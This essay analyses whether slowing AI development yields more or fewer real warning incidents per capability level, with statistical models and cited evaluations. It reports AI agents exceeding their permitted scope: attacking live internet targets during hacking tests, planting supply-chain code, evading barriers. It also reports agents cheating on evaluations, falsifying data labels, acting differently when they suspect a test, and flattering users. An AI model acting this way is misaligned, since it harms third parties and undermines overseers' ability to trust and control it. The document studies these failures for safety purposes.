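# Does slowing AI bring more or fewer warning incidents at each capability level?

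## What counts as a warning, and what is being slowed?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems release stronger ones every few months, and researchers, campaigners and governments have argued for several years over whether to slow that pace. One argument for slowing down is that if each generation of systems remains the most capable for longer, people have more time to see how it fails while the damage is still modest, and a better chance of fixing the cause before a more powerful system arrives with the same fault.

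The opposing view starts from the fact that failures come from use. A slowdown that keeps new systems out of people's hands also prevents many accidents. Because governments tend to act after accidents, having fewer of them would put less pressure on legislatures, regulators and companies to adapt. The world might then be less prepared after a decade with few accidents than after a few years with many.

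Few authors have asked exactly this question. The two positions mostly appear as single steps in other debates, such as the one about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* briefly agreed that a sudden jump in ability would mean fewer "warning shots", then argued about whether to expect a jump. In the debate over pausing AI, *How to think about slowing AI* lists the chance to demonstrate the risks of powerful systems among the benefits of extra time, but does not ask how many demonstrations the time would bring. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, among the objections it collects, the contrary suspicion that faster work now may make later progress smoother, and that smoothness may matter more for safety than duration. A related idea about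 how AI products reach the public appears in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan. Cotra restates Narayanan's idea that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to meet failures in real conditions before it can improve, which takes time, partly because people may not want to be test subjects.

### Warning incidents

A warning incident is a real failure or misuse of an AI system, small enough to recover from, that reveals a danger larger systems could pose. For example, a commenter in the *Homogeneity* discussion imagined an AI system that deceives a chief executive into handing over all of the company's money and then spends it on some purpose of its own. That would be a disaster for the company, but the rest of the world would carry on. Investigators could reconstruct what happened, and anyone could see that a more capable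 system might deceive a finance ministry in the same way.

The word "real" excludes laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers arrange the circumstances so that a behaviour will show itself. In the best-known example, an AI agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of running the race. Researchers learned something about badly chosen rewards, though some thought the point obvious, and nobody lost anything. A benchmark result is even less like a warning incident. A high score on a hacking test may be alarming, but it shows what a model can do when asked, and nothing has yet gone wrong. A catastrophe doesn't count either, because although it might reveal the same danger as a warning incident, it would leave nobody able to use the lesson.

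People who study these questions disagree about how serious an event must be to count as a warning. One participant in the *Homogeneity* exchange had assumed that it must involve a death or the loss of millions of dollars, because a warning was supposed to persuade people whom ordinary evidence had not. Another required only that an event could create consensus among experts, and thought that problems caught during training could do so. The first participant partly came to agree. A third, who wrote the post, maintained that having studied reactor meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

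A warning is best defined as an event that nobody staged or intended and that affected something outside the experiment. A test that spills over into other people's computers therefore counts, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Requiring deaths or millions of dollars in damage seems too strict, because it would leave too few cases to compare fast and slow AI development, and because the definition should leave severity open. Counting everything a researcher can provoke in a test is too broad, since the number of such findings depends mainly on how many researchers are looking.

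*Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, distinguishes a warning shot from a "warning sign", which can be a publicity campaign or an unusually persuasive book, and from a "fire alarm", a sign that creates common knowledge that a technology threatens humanity's existence. According to the entry, writers also use all three terms as synonyms. If books and campaigns are counted as warnings, nearly every slowdown will bring more warnings, because people will have more time to produce them.

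### When an incident is of any use

People can learn from an incident only if five conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the incident occurs, people survive it and are still able to respond, they notice it, they understand it, and they have enough time left to act.

An incident can serve as a warning only if we survive it, and a dangerous system may fail in a large way without first failing in small ones. Survival also has to include the ability to respond. A severe pandemic engineered with AI help would leave most of humanity alive, but it could occupy every government for two years while AI development continued at its old speed.

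How much attention an incident gets depends more on visible disruption than on technical severity. In 2015, attackers broke into the systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. Security specialists took it very seriously, but hardly anyone else remembers it. In 2021, a ransomware gang hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline anyway, drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States, and the White House stepped in.

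Incidents also need to be sudden enough for people to notice them. Gradual failures can make people calmer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the first cases of AI systems deceiving people or trying to escape have already happened, in small and incoherent ways, and that researchers are now "inoculated against concern". If they are right, extra incidents at low capability levels could do more harm than good. But this is a claim about psychology, and a few years of researchers dismissing toy examples is weak evidence for it.

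Understanding an incident means knowing that an AI system was responsible and knowing why it did what it did. The first can be impossible to establish. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help might carry no trace of the chatbot. The second is hard even when the developer has complete records. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the same website, describes the usual response to unexpected behaviour as retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without explaining what went wrong inside it. Its example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, which persisted in August 2025, months after high-profile cases that had ended in psychosis and suicide. Such retraining may hide the fault that the incident revealed. People may also draw the wrong lesson, for instance that the system failed because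 it was not intelligent enough and that the remedy is a more intelligent one.

Acting on an incident also takes time, and how much depends on the action needed. A company can withdraw a product in an afternoon, but a treaty takes years. The response lag is the interval from an incident to a change in safeguards, practice or law, and it is shorter if someone has prepared the response beforehand. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another forum post, suggests agreeing in advance with sceptical audiences that a particular event would count as a tipping point. However, the same discussion cites a study in which sceptics expected to revise their estimates of the danger only a little, even after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

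So more incidents do not necessarily mean more lessons. Counting incidents first is still worthwhile, because an incident has to happen before it can meet any of the later conditions.

### Counting by level and counting by year

A capability level is a band of AI ability within which the same kinds of failure are possible. The length of task a model can complete unaided is a rough way to mark these bands. A system that can do an hour's work can write a faulty program or a convincing fraudulent email. One that can do a week's work can plan an intrusion, carry it out and cover its tracks, so it can fail in ways that people would not have seen in the weaker system, however long they used it. A level's time at the frontier is how long it remains the highest in use.

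The capability bands are a simplification. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns against treating capability as a single line that ends in superintelligence, since developers can also build narrower or less autonomous systems that are less dangerous. Models are also uneven, and can be strong at programming but poor at something a child can do. But some notion of level is hard to avoid, because the number of failures people have seen matters mainly relative to the failures that are about to become possible.

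Suppose that, at the fast pace, each capability level lasts six months and the world sees 24 warning incidents a year, or 12 per level. Now suppose a slowdown stretches each level to two years and halves the incidents to 12 a year because new models reach fewer users. Someone who follows the news will see half as many failures each year, but an engineer preparing for the next level will have 24 cases to study instead of 12.

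The slowdown has halved the number of cases per year and doubled the number per level. The number per level rises whenever the time each level spends at the frontier grows by a larger factor than the yearly number falls. If the same slowdown had stretched each level to only nine months, the engineer would have had 9 cases per level, and both counts would have fallen.

Whether to count incidents per capability level or per year depends on who is supposed to learn from them. Developers and safety researchers need the count per level, because they have to understand one class of failure before a worse one becomes possible. For voters and legislators, the count per year matters more, since a dozen incidents in a year may not hold their attention as two dozen would. I suspect the two views disagree partly because one side is counting incidents per level and the other per year.

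The yearly number of incidents depends on exposure, which is how much people use a system in conditions where it could fail, measured in runs, users or hours. A model that nobody uses has no exposure and will produce no incidents, however long it stays at the frontier. Any estimate of how a slowdown affects warnings must therefore include its effect on exposure, using the simple formula in the next section. That effect depends on what exactly is being slowed.

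### Training, release and internal use

*The AGI awakeness valley of doom* uses "slowing AI" to mean anything that makes superintelligence arrive later than it would have by default. This includes coordinated pauses, scaling policies that tie each step in a company's AI capability to safety measures, and decisions not to speed up when speeding up was expected. The definition is too broad to be much help with the question of warnings, because three different activities can slow down and they affect exposure differently.

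Slowing the training of more capable models delays the next capability level. Customers can still use models at the current level, and that use can grow for as long as the delay lasts. The argument about small failures concerns this kind of slowdown.

A slowdown can apply to releases instead of training. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a phased slowdown of frontier releases, modeled on reciprocal arms control, that developers might accept more readily than a halt to training. But if training continues, the public keeps using models at the old capability level while the company moves on to the next level, and perhaps the one after that. When the company releases a new model, outsiders may skip a level without experiencing its characteristic failures. A limited release to selected outside users, with monitoring, provides some of that experience.

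Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including for research, before or without public release. Slowing it reduces exposure in the place where the newest systems always run first. It may also slow training, to the extent that the developer uses its models to build their successors. Writers on slowdowns have mostly ignored this case. *How to think about slowing AI*, for example, measures the time until dangerous systems are "deployed" and notes in a footnote that deployment is not all-or-nothing, but it does not separately consider models used only by their developer. This gap is serious because outsiders learn of incidents inside a company only if the company discloses them or someone outside it gets hurt.

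### One firm or the whole frontier

None of this extends the time spent at a capability level by much if only one firm does it. If a company with a four-month lead holds back its next model for a year, the old level stays at the frontier for only four extra months, until a competitor catches up. Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in his own name, calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", where a firm slows down knowing that it will fall behind, and groups both under individual restraint. In collective restraint, several actors slow down together, through an agreement or under a regulator.

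*How to think about slowing AI* says that a uniform slowdown of all dangerous AI would be "great", but that a leading, safety-conscious laboratory does harm if it slows now and alone, because this delays dangerous systems only slightly and lets less careful competitors take the lead. The warning incidents at the next capability level then happen elsewhere, possibly at a firm less interested in reporting them.

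Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen proposed a much broader slowdown than one by a single firm in July 2026. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, they want a deal between all major world powers that would spread the approach to superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If it held, a slowdown on that scale would multiply everyone's time at the frontier. Carlsmith doubts that it could hold for decades, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. He cites an estimate that this requirement halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith allows that the rate might well fall during a pause, but it might also rise if AI takes over more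 of the research.

The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its breadth. Carlsmith prefers restraint at each new capability level to a single long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. *How to think about slowing AI* gives a reason for this preference, which is that progress may partly catch up with its old trend once a temporary slowdown ends. Powerful systems would then arrive later, but the period just before them would be shorter. A pause could therefore add a year to the level where it falls and take months away from later levels, where failures are more dangerous and experience would be more valuable.

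## Why might slower progress bring more warnings at each level?

When progress is slower, systems at each capability level spend longer at the frontier, so there is more time for their faults to appear. The number of extra warnings depends on how rare the failures are, how heavily people use the systems, and how many failures become known.

### The expected number of incidents

Before the next level arrives, people can expect to see N warning incidents, where

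N = λ × u × T × d

The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of warning incidents per unit of use. Multiplying it by the amount of use per month, u, and the time at the frontier in months, T, gives the expected number of incidents. The share seen, d, is the fraction of those incidents that someone notices and discloses to people who can act on them.

N is an average, so N = 1 does not guarantee an incident. If each of n runs has a small, independent chance p of producing an incident that people see, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. Since np is N, the chance of seeing at least one incident is about 1 − e^(−N).

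In an invented example, a model fails in some worrying way once in 10 million runs, customers run it 10 million times a month, and half of the incidents come to light. If the next capability level arrives after two months, two incidents will have happened on average and people will have seen one of them, so N = 1 and the chance of at least one warning is 63%. If the next level takes six months, N = 3 and the chance is 95%. For a failure ten times rarer, the same extra time raises the chance only from about 10% to 26%.

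| How often the failure occurs | N after 2 months | Chance of a warning | N after 6 months | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million runs | 1 | 63% | 3 | 95% |
| Once in 100 million runs | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Once in 1 billion runs | 0.01 | 1% | 0.03 | 3% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the failure rate and use stay constant. It also assumes that a slowdown changes T but not λ, u or d, which is doubtful.

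Incidents are often not independent. For example, someone posts a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, and thousands of people copy it the same afternoon. Such clustering makes a common failure as easy to miss as a rarer one. If visible incidents come in bursts of five, an average of one incident in two months (N = 1) is only a fifth of a burst, and the chance of any warning in that time falls from 63% to 18%. Tripling the time raises it to 45%.

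### Rare failures

Extra time raises the chance of a warning by the largest proportion when failures are rare. When N is small, 1 − e^(−N) is almost equal to N, so tripling T almost triples the chance. A common failure would probably have appeared anyway, so extra time adds little. In percentage points, though, tripling T has the largest effect on failures between these extremes. When N is a little over a half, the chance of a warning rises from 42% to 81%.

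The rarest failures will probably stay hidden at either pace. If a failure occurs once in 100 million runs, there is still a 74% chance that nobody sees it in six months. At the same level of use, it would take five years for the chance of a warning to reach 95%. If this failure becomes catastrophic at the next capability level, the slowdown will have helped only a little.

Developers can find some rare failures without waiting for customers to run into them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. They estimated each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when a single try produces no harmful answer. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to the riskiest query in a much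 larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This weakens the case for waiting, but only for behaviours that testers have thought to look for. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble what customers will send. Jones and colleagues point out that a few queries often carry most of the risk, so λ is an average over many harmless uses and a few dangerous ones. A month of extra use by people who never send the dangerous queries will reveal very little.

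### What a quiet period shows

A level may also pass without any incident. If each of n uses has the same independent chance ε of failing, the chance of no failures is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest ε consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so ε is about 3/n. If nothing has gone wrong in n uses, then, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This follows from the N = 3 row of the calculation above, because a failure that common would have happened at least once with 95% probability.

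*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact version to a rule that would give an AI agent more freedom after ten clean approvals. After ten clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 25.9%. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh trial is about 8%. A single failure considerably increases the evidence needed. In a simulated control task, *CORE-RL* (2026) needed 45 clean episodes to show at 90% confidence that a system failed less than 5% of the time, but 77 episodes if one of them had failed and 105 if two had.

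The rarer a harm is, the more tests are needed to detect it, and the number soon exceeds what testers can run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and counts an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than a needless delay. To approve a release, this regulator needs 915 clean tests if the harm would occur once in 100 tries, 9,204 if once in 1,000, and 92,097 if once in 10,000. The paper describes the first figure as comfortably achievable with existing practice and the last as out of reach. Failures as rare as those in the invented case would therefore have to be discovered in use.

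In that case, six months of use is 60 million runs. If nobody reports an incident in that time, then by the rule of three the rate of reported incidents is probably below one in 20 million runs. Half of all incidents go unreported, so the true rate could be as high as one in 10 million, which is one incident a month at 10 million runs a month. In general, if use is steady and T months pass without a report, there could still be up to 3/(d × T) incidents a month, where d is the share of incidents that are reported. With half reported, that limit is three a month after two months and one a month after six, regardless of the number of runs.

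All this applies only to the system people have been using. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that they hold only under assumptions the audits do not test, including that results carry over from one setting to another. The next capability level is a new setting almost by definition. A long quiet period is good evidence that the current level is fairly safe, but it gives no upper bound on how often the next one will fail.

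### When use grows

People take time to adopt a new model, so use seldom stays steady. If customers run the model 10 million times in its first month, and monthly use grows by 10 million each month, they will have run it 30 million times after two months and 210 million times after six, so tripling the time multiplies exposure by seven. The chance of seeing the one-in-100-million failure rises from 14% to 65%, compared with a rise from 10% to 26% under steady use.

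If use of each new capability level grows gradually, slower progress should bring more warnings at that level, because a fast schedule replaces each level just as people begin to use it heavily. The effect is weaker if customers move straight from one model to its successor, as they do when a company upgrades the model behind an existing product, because heavy use then starts on the first day.

Two economic models of adoption use different parts of the formula. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that the best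 pace of adoption depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world adoption, faster adoption generally reveals harms and lets people react to them sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on T and Gans's on u, both of which concern how quickly people adopt a technology. Slowing training instead changes how quickly the next capability level replaces the current one. The two recommendations conflict less if these speeds can differ, because a society could adopt each level quickly and still take a long time to reach the next.

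### Repeats and new kinds

The tenth report of the same failure teaches less than the first, so N overstates how much people learn. A better measure is the number of distinct kinds of failure they have seen. If the expected count for one kind is N, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−N). Summing these chances over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen.

Suppose the model in the invented case has ten common kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10 million runs, and a hundred rare kinds, each occurring once in 100 million. With steady use, people will have seen 20 incidents of about 16 kinds after two months, and 60 incidents of about 35 kinds after six months. The number of incidents triples, but the number of kinds only slightly more than doubles. Of the roughly 20 kinds that first appear in the extra four months, about 16 are rare ones that a fast schedule would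 have missed.

Real data show a similar pattern. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, studied 5,001 sessions in which people used coding agents on public software projects. A language model identified and described the failures, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure. That chance started at about 0.15 and fell slowly to below 0.1. Their procedure needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that it was below 0.1. Every failure is new at the start, so when the chance has fallen from 0.15 to 0.1, two failures in three are still of a new kind.

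These were ordinary coding failures, and few would count as warning incidents. Li and colleagues list further limits. Their method treats trivial and disastrous failures alike, and no amount of sampling can rule out an extremely unlikely event that does unlimited harm. They also assume that every session comes from the same fixed mix of tasks, so the chance of seeing a new kind of failure can only fall as sessions accumulate. But customers keep finding new uses for a model, and each use may bring new failures.

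How quickly the returns diminish depends on how finely one sorts the failures. Returns never diminish if every small variation counts as a new kind of failure, and they stop after the first incident if "the agent did something harmful" is a single kind. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new when the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. That seems the right definition for warnings too, because it ties the count to the work developers still have to do.

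Their work builds on an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, which gives a quick check on whether more time at a level is still likely to reveal new kinds of incident. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents so far. In the example with ten common and a hundred rare kinds, that comes to 64% after two months and 40% after six. A developer who calculated 5% from its incident log would have little reason to wait for more incidents at that level, though it might still need time to fix what it had already found.

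### Models that stay in use

People keep using a model after a better one appears. Businesses build products on particular models and run them for months or years, so exposure to a level continues after T. One could object that fast progress therefore loses no lessons, because each level eventually produces all the incidents it was going to produce.

A warning incident can inform the decision to build or release the next level only if it is seen before that level arrives, and many come too late. If a new level arrives every two months, an incident in the fifth month after a level arrives reaches developers when two more capable levels are already in use. Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity.

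The objection has some force, because a late incident can still help with later levels. If the danger it reveals becomes serious only three levels up, people have 3T months to see it, which is six months at the fast pace and eighteen at the slow one. If we assume, in the objection's favor, that use of the old model never declines, the common failure in the invented case is 95% likely to appear in time even at the fast pace, so slowing down adds almost nothing. For the failure ten times rarer, slowing down still raises the chance from 26% to 59%. Continued use of older models weakens the exposure argument for common failures that become dangerous only much later. It has little effect on the argument for rare failures, and none for failures that become dangerous at the very next level.

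The response lag has the opposite effect. An incident on the last day before the next level arrives is of little use if changing the safeguards takes six weeks. With that lag, people can act in time only on incidents from about the first two weeks of a two-month level, but on those from the first four and a half months of a six-month level. Tripling T, the time spent at the level, therefore multiplies the useful period by nine. With a three-month lag, a two-month level has no useful period. Investigation takes up part of the lag, and *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, lists in-depth study of individual AI incidents, with external audits, among the things to do with the time that slower development would provide.

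A warning that depends on watching a trend is especially easy to miss when progress is fast. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes treating AI as very dangerous if it triples the pace of a company's software research, and treating a doubling as an early warning. A company could notice the doubling by seeing that it had made three years' worth of progress in eighteen months. But if progress speeds up so suddenly that the pace triples before those eighteen months are over, this sign will come too late.

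Some levels deserve more extra time than others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a slowdown should maximise the useful work people do close to the dangerous capabilities, partly because they learn more from experiments there. The formula for N leaves this out, since it counts a failure in a harmless chatbot the same as one in a system one step from being able to do serious damage.

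### How late people notice

A warning can be likely at a given level and still come late in it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) studied this delay directly in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, but for tests of AI systems rather than incidents in use. They measure danger on a single scale, and it rises as AI improves. At each point on the scale, the available tests have some sensitivity, meaning the rate at which they detect that a system has become that dangerous. Tests for dangers beyond the system's real ability always come back negative, so people know only the highest level of danger that some test has detected, which is a lower limit on the true level.

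If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that nobody has noticed a system crossing a threshold is e^(−kx), where x is how far the system has gone past the threshold. This is the formula for the chance of seeing no incident, with kx in place of N. If sensitivity varies along the scale, the integral of sensitivity over that distance replaces kx.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI moves up one point per step of progress. The expected lag between crossing the threshold and noticing is half a step with good tests and a step and a half with tests a quarter as sensitive. With the weaker tests, there is also a chance of just under 10% that nobody ever notices. The lag triples instead of quadrupling because the average leaves out crossings that nobody detects. Bova and colleagues then suppose that testing becomes very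 thin from point 6 onwards, which raises the chance of missing the crossing to about 10% with the good tests and 40% with the weaker ones. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the researchers say they could not yet infer real sensitivities from published evaluations.

Their model measures the lag in steps of progress, not months. A lag of one and a half steps is three months if each step takes two months, and nine months if each takes six. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the extra time to raise the chance of detection at each step. Otherwise, the world is just as far past the threshold when someone notices.

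In the model, rerunning an unchanged set of tests gives the same results, so extra months of testing are useful only if someone deliberately builds new tests. In ordinary use, customers keep trying new things without anyone planning it. In the invented case, with half an incident seen per month, the average wait for the first warning is two months at either pace. Two months is a whole capability level at the fast pace but a third of one at the slow pace.

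Bova and colleagues also doubt that testing after release will make up for rushed testing before it. Outsiders can examine a released model without the same deadline, but the teams most concerned with serious risks also have to prepare for the next model. Bova and colleagues see little reason to expect people to quickly revise how dangerous they think a released system is until it causes a surprising and concrete harm.

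## What could make a slowdown bring fewer warnings?

The invented case tripled the time at the frontier and held the other three terms fixed, but a real slowdown would change those too. Developers with more time may build better safeguards, which lowers the failure rate. If they give a model to fewer people, monthly use falls. And if more of that use takes place inside companies with no duty to report accidents, outsiders see a smaller share of what goes wrong.

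### The break-even condition

Suppose a slowdown makes each level last k times as long, and write λ′, u′ and d′ for the failure rate, monthly use and share seen while it is in force. The expected number of warnings at a level changes from λ × u × T × d to λ′ × u′ × kT × d′. Dividing the new number by the old one gives

N′/N = k × (λ′/λ) × (u′/u) × (d′/d)

The slowdown brings more warnings at that level if this product is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1.

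In the invented case, a two-month level gave N = 1 and a 63% chance of at least one warning. Now suppose each level lasts six months, better safeguards halve the failure rate, and a limited release cuts use to a quarter. Then N = 3 × ½ × ¼ = 0.375, and the chance of at least one warning falls to 31%, even though the level lasts three times as long.

| What changes when a level lasts three times as long | N | Chance of a warning |
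|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3 | 95% |
| Failure rate halves | 1.5 | 78% |
| Use falls to a quarter | 0.75 | 53% |
| Failure rate halves and use falls to a quarter | 0.375 | 31% |
| As above, and half as many incidents come to light | 0.19 | 17% |

If the failure rate halves and use falls to a quarter, a level would have to last eight times as long, or sixteen months, to bring N back to 1. If secrecy also halves the share of failures seen, the level would have to last thirty-two months.

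The amount of use probably matters most, because it can change by the largest factor. A public product may have millions of users and a limited release a few hundred, whereas no plausible slowdown would make a capability level last a thousand times as long. The share of incidents that people see can't exceed 100%, so if they already see half, complete openness can at most double the number of warnings.

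Extra months at a level can only add incidents, so the total falls only if the slowdown also reduces incidents in the months that the level would have had anyway. Suppose developers repair part of a fault after two months, and the failure rate drops to three eighths of what it was for the remaining four. N is then 1.75 instead of 3, so the slowdown still brings more warnings. A limited release that starts on the first day can bring fewer, because it also affects the original months.

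How customers adopt a model also matters, because u is an average over the whole level. If use grows by 10 million runs each month, as in the earlier example, stretching a level from two months to six multiplies exposure by seven. If the slowdown also halves the failure rate and cuts every month's use to a quarter, the level brings 7 × ½ × ¼ = 0.875 times as many warnings, which is close to no change.

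### Safer, or less visible?

Very different slowdowns can produce the same number of visible warnings. In the invented case, two incidents happen in two months and people see one of them. If each level lasts three times as long and one of the other terms falls to an eighth, people see 0.375 incidents on average, whichever term falls.

| What falls to an eighth | Incidents that happen | Incidents people see |
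|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Use | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Share seen | 6 | 0.375 |

A lower failure rate is a gain, since warnings fall because there are fewer incidents, and customers can use the system as much as before. But if warnings fall because people notice a smaller share of incidents, that is a loss. Six incidents happen, nearly all of them unnoticed, and anyone who reads the news will conclude that the slowdown has worked.

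A fall in use is harder to judge, because it prevents harm while it lasts but leaves each run as likely to go wrong as before. When the developer opens the model to everyone, incidents will arrive at the old rate, and engineers will have had few cases to study.

Safer models would also give people who design safety tests less to work from, because they rely largely on past incidents. In a review of four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic admits that it had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also found past incidents valuable for assessing a model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).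 AISI said that how to spot failures no earlier model had shown was an "urgent and open technical question". Fewer failures still seem well worth having, even if they leave test designers with fewer case studies.

### Does the failure rate rise with capability?

The number of incidents at each capability level depends on how a slowdown changes the failure rate at that level. The number per year also depends on whether more capable systems fail more often. If they do, a slowdown reduces yearly incidents even if the failure rate at each level stays the same, because the world spends longer with less capable systems, which fail less.

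In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of how often five models broke the rules of its hacking tests. Each test asks a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network without leaving the permitted area, and an automated monitor then reads the record of what the model did. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in either direction as capability increases, and suggests that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

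A few days later the institute had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In 10 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in their 44 runs.

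Those numbers are weak evidence of a steep rise at the top of the range. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the nine failures were not independent. By the rule of three, the other models' 44 clean runs show only that their combined failure rate is probably below 7%.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI found no resulting harm and says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

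The report contains some direct evidence that fast progress raises the failure rate. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If each capability level had lasted longer, testers would have had more time to notice that precautions adequate for earlier models were no longer enough for the new ones.

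In September AISI reported on a simulation built around this kind of failure. It again switched off the filters, but this time the models could not reach live systems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The software was outside the scope of the test. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

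On these figures the failure rate rises with each new model, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports mostly the opposite. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Because both models were given the same tasks, differences in how people used them cannot explain the gap.

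| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain attack completed in AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Serious flag on a staff coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Substantial attack on a planted, off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempt to get round a warning or barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcome in an office task, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
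| False data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The firm Apollo Research ran the data-labelling test 10,000 times on Astra but only 100 times on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra's written reasoning often included comments that it might be under test. For these reasons, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way.

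GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varies nearly five-hundredfold between the rows of this table, so a failure rate depends on the setting as well as the model. One sentence in the instructions can change the rate more than a new generation of model does. The system card also gives results from AISI's supply chain test, which are lower than the 29.2% that AISI later published. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. That is a thirtyfold difference, compared with less than fivefold between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's September figures.

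Part of the disagreement may also come from what each test counts. AISI's headline figure combines how often a model attempts an attack with how often its attempts succeed. Better training can make attempts rarer while greater ability makes each one more likely to succeed. Ability has risen. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December test on a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were assigned to break in, so the test doesn't measure how often they would attempt an attack unasked.

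This explanation does not explain every result. In OpenAI's planted-target test, Astra also faced a very hard task with a forbidden shortcut, but it never attacked the target. OpenAI designed that test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on the test itself, although its training penalises cheating in general.

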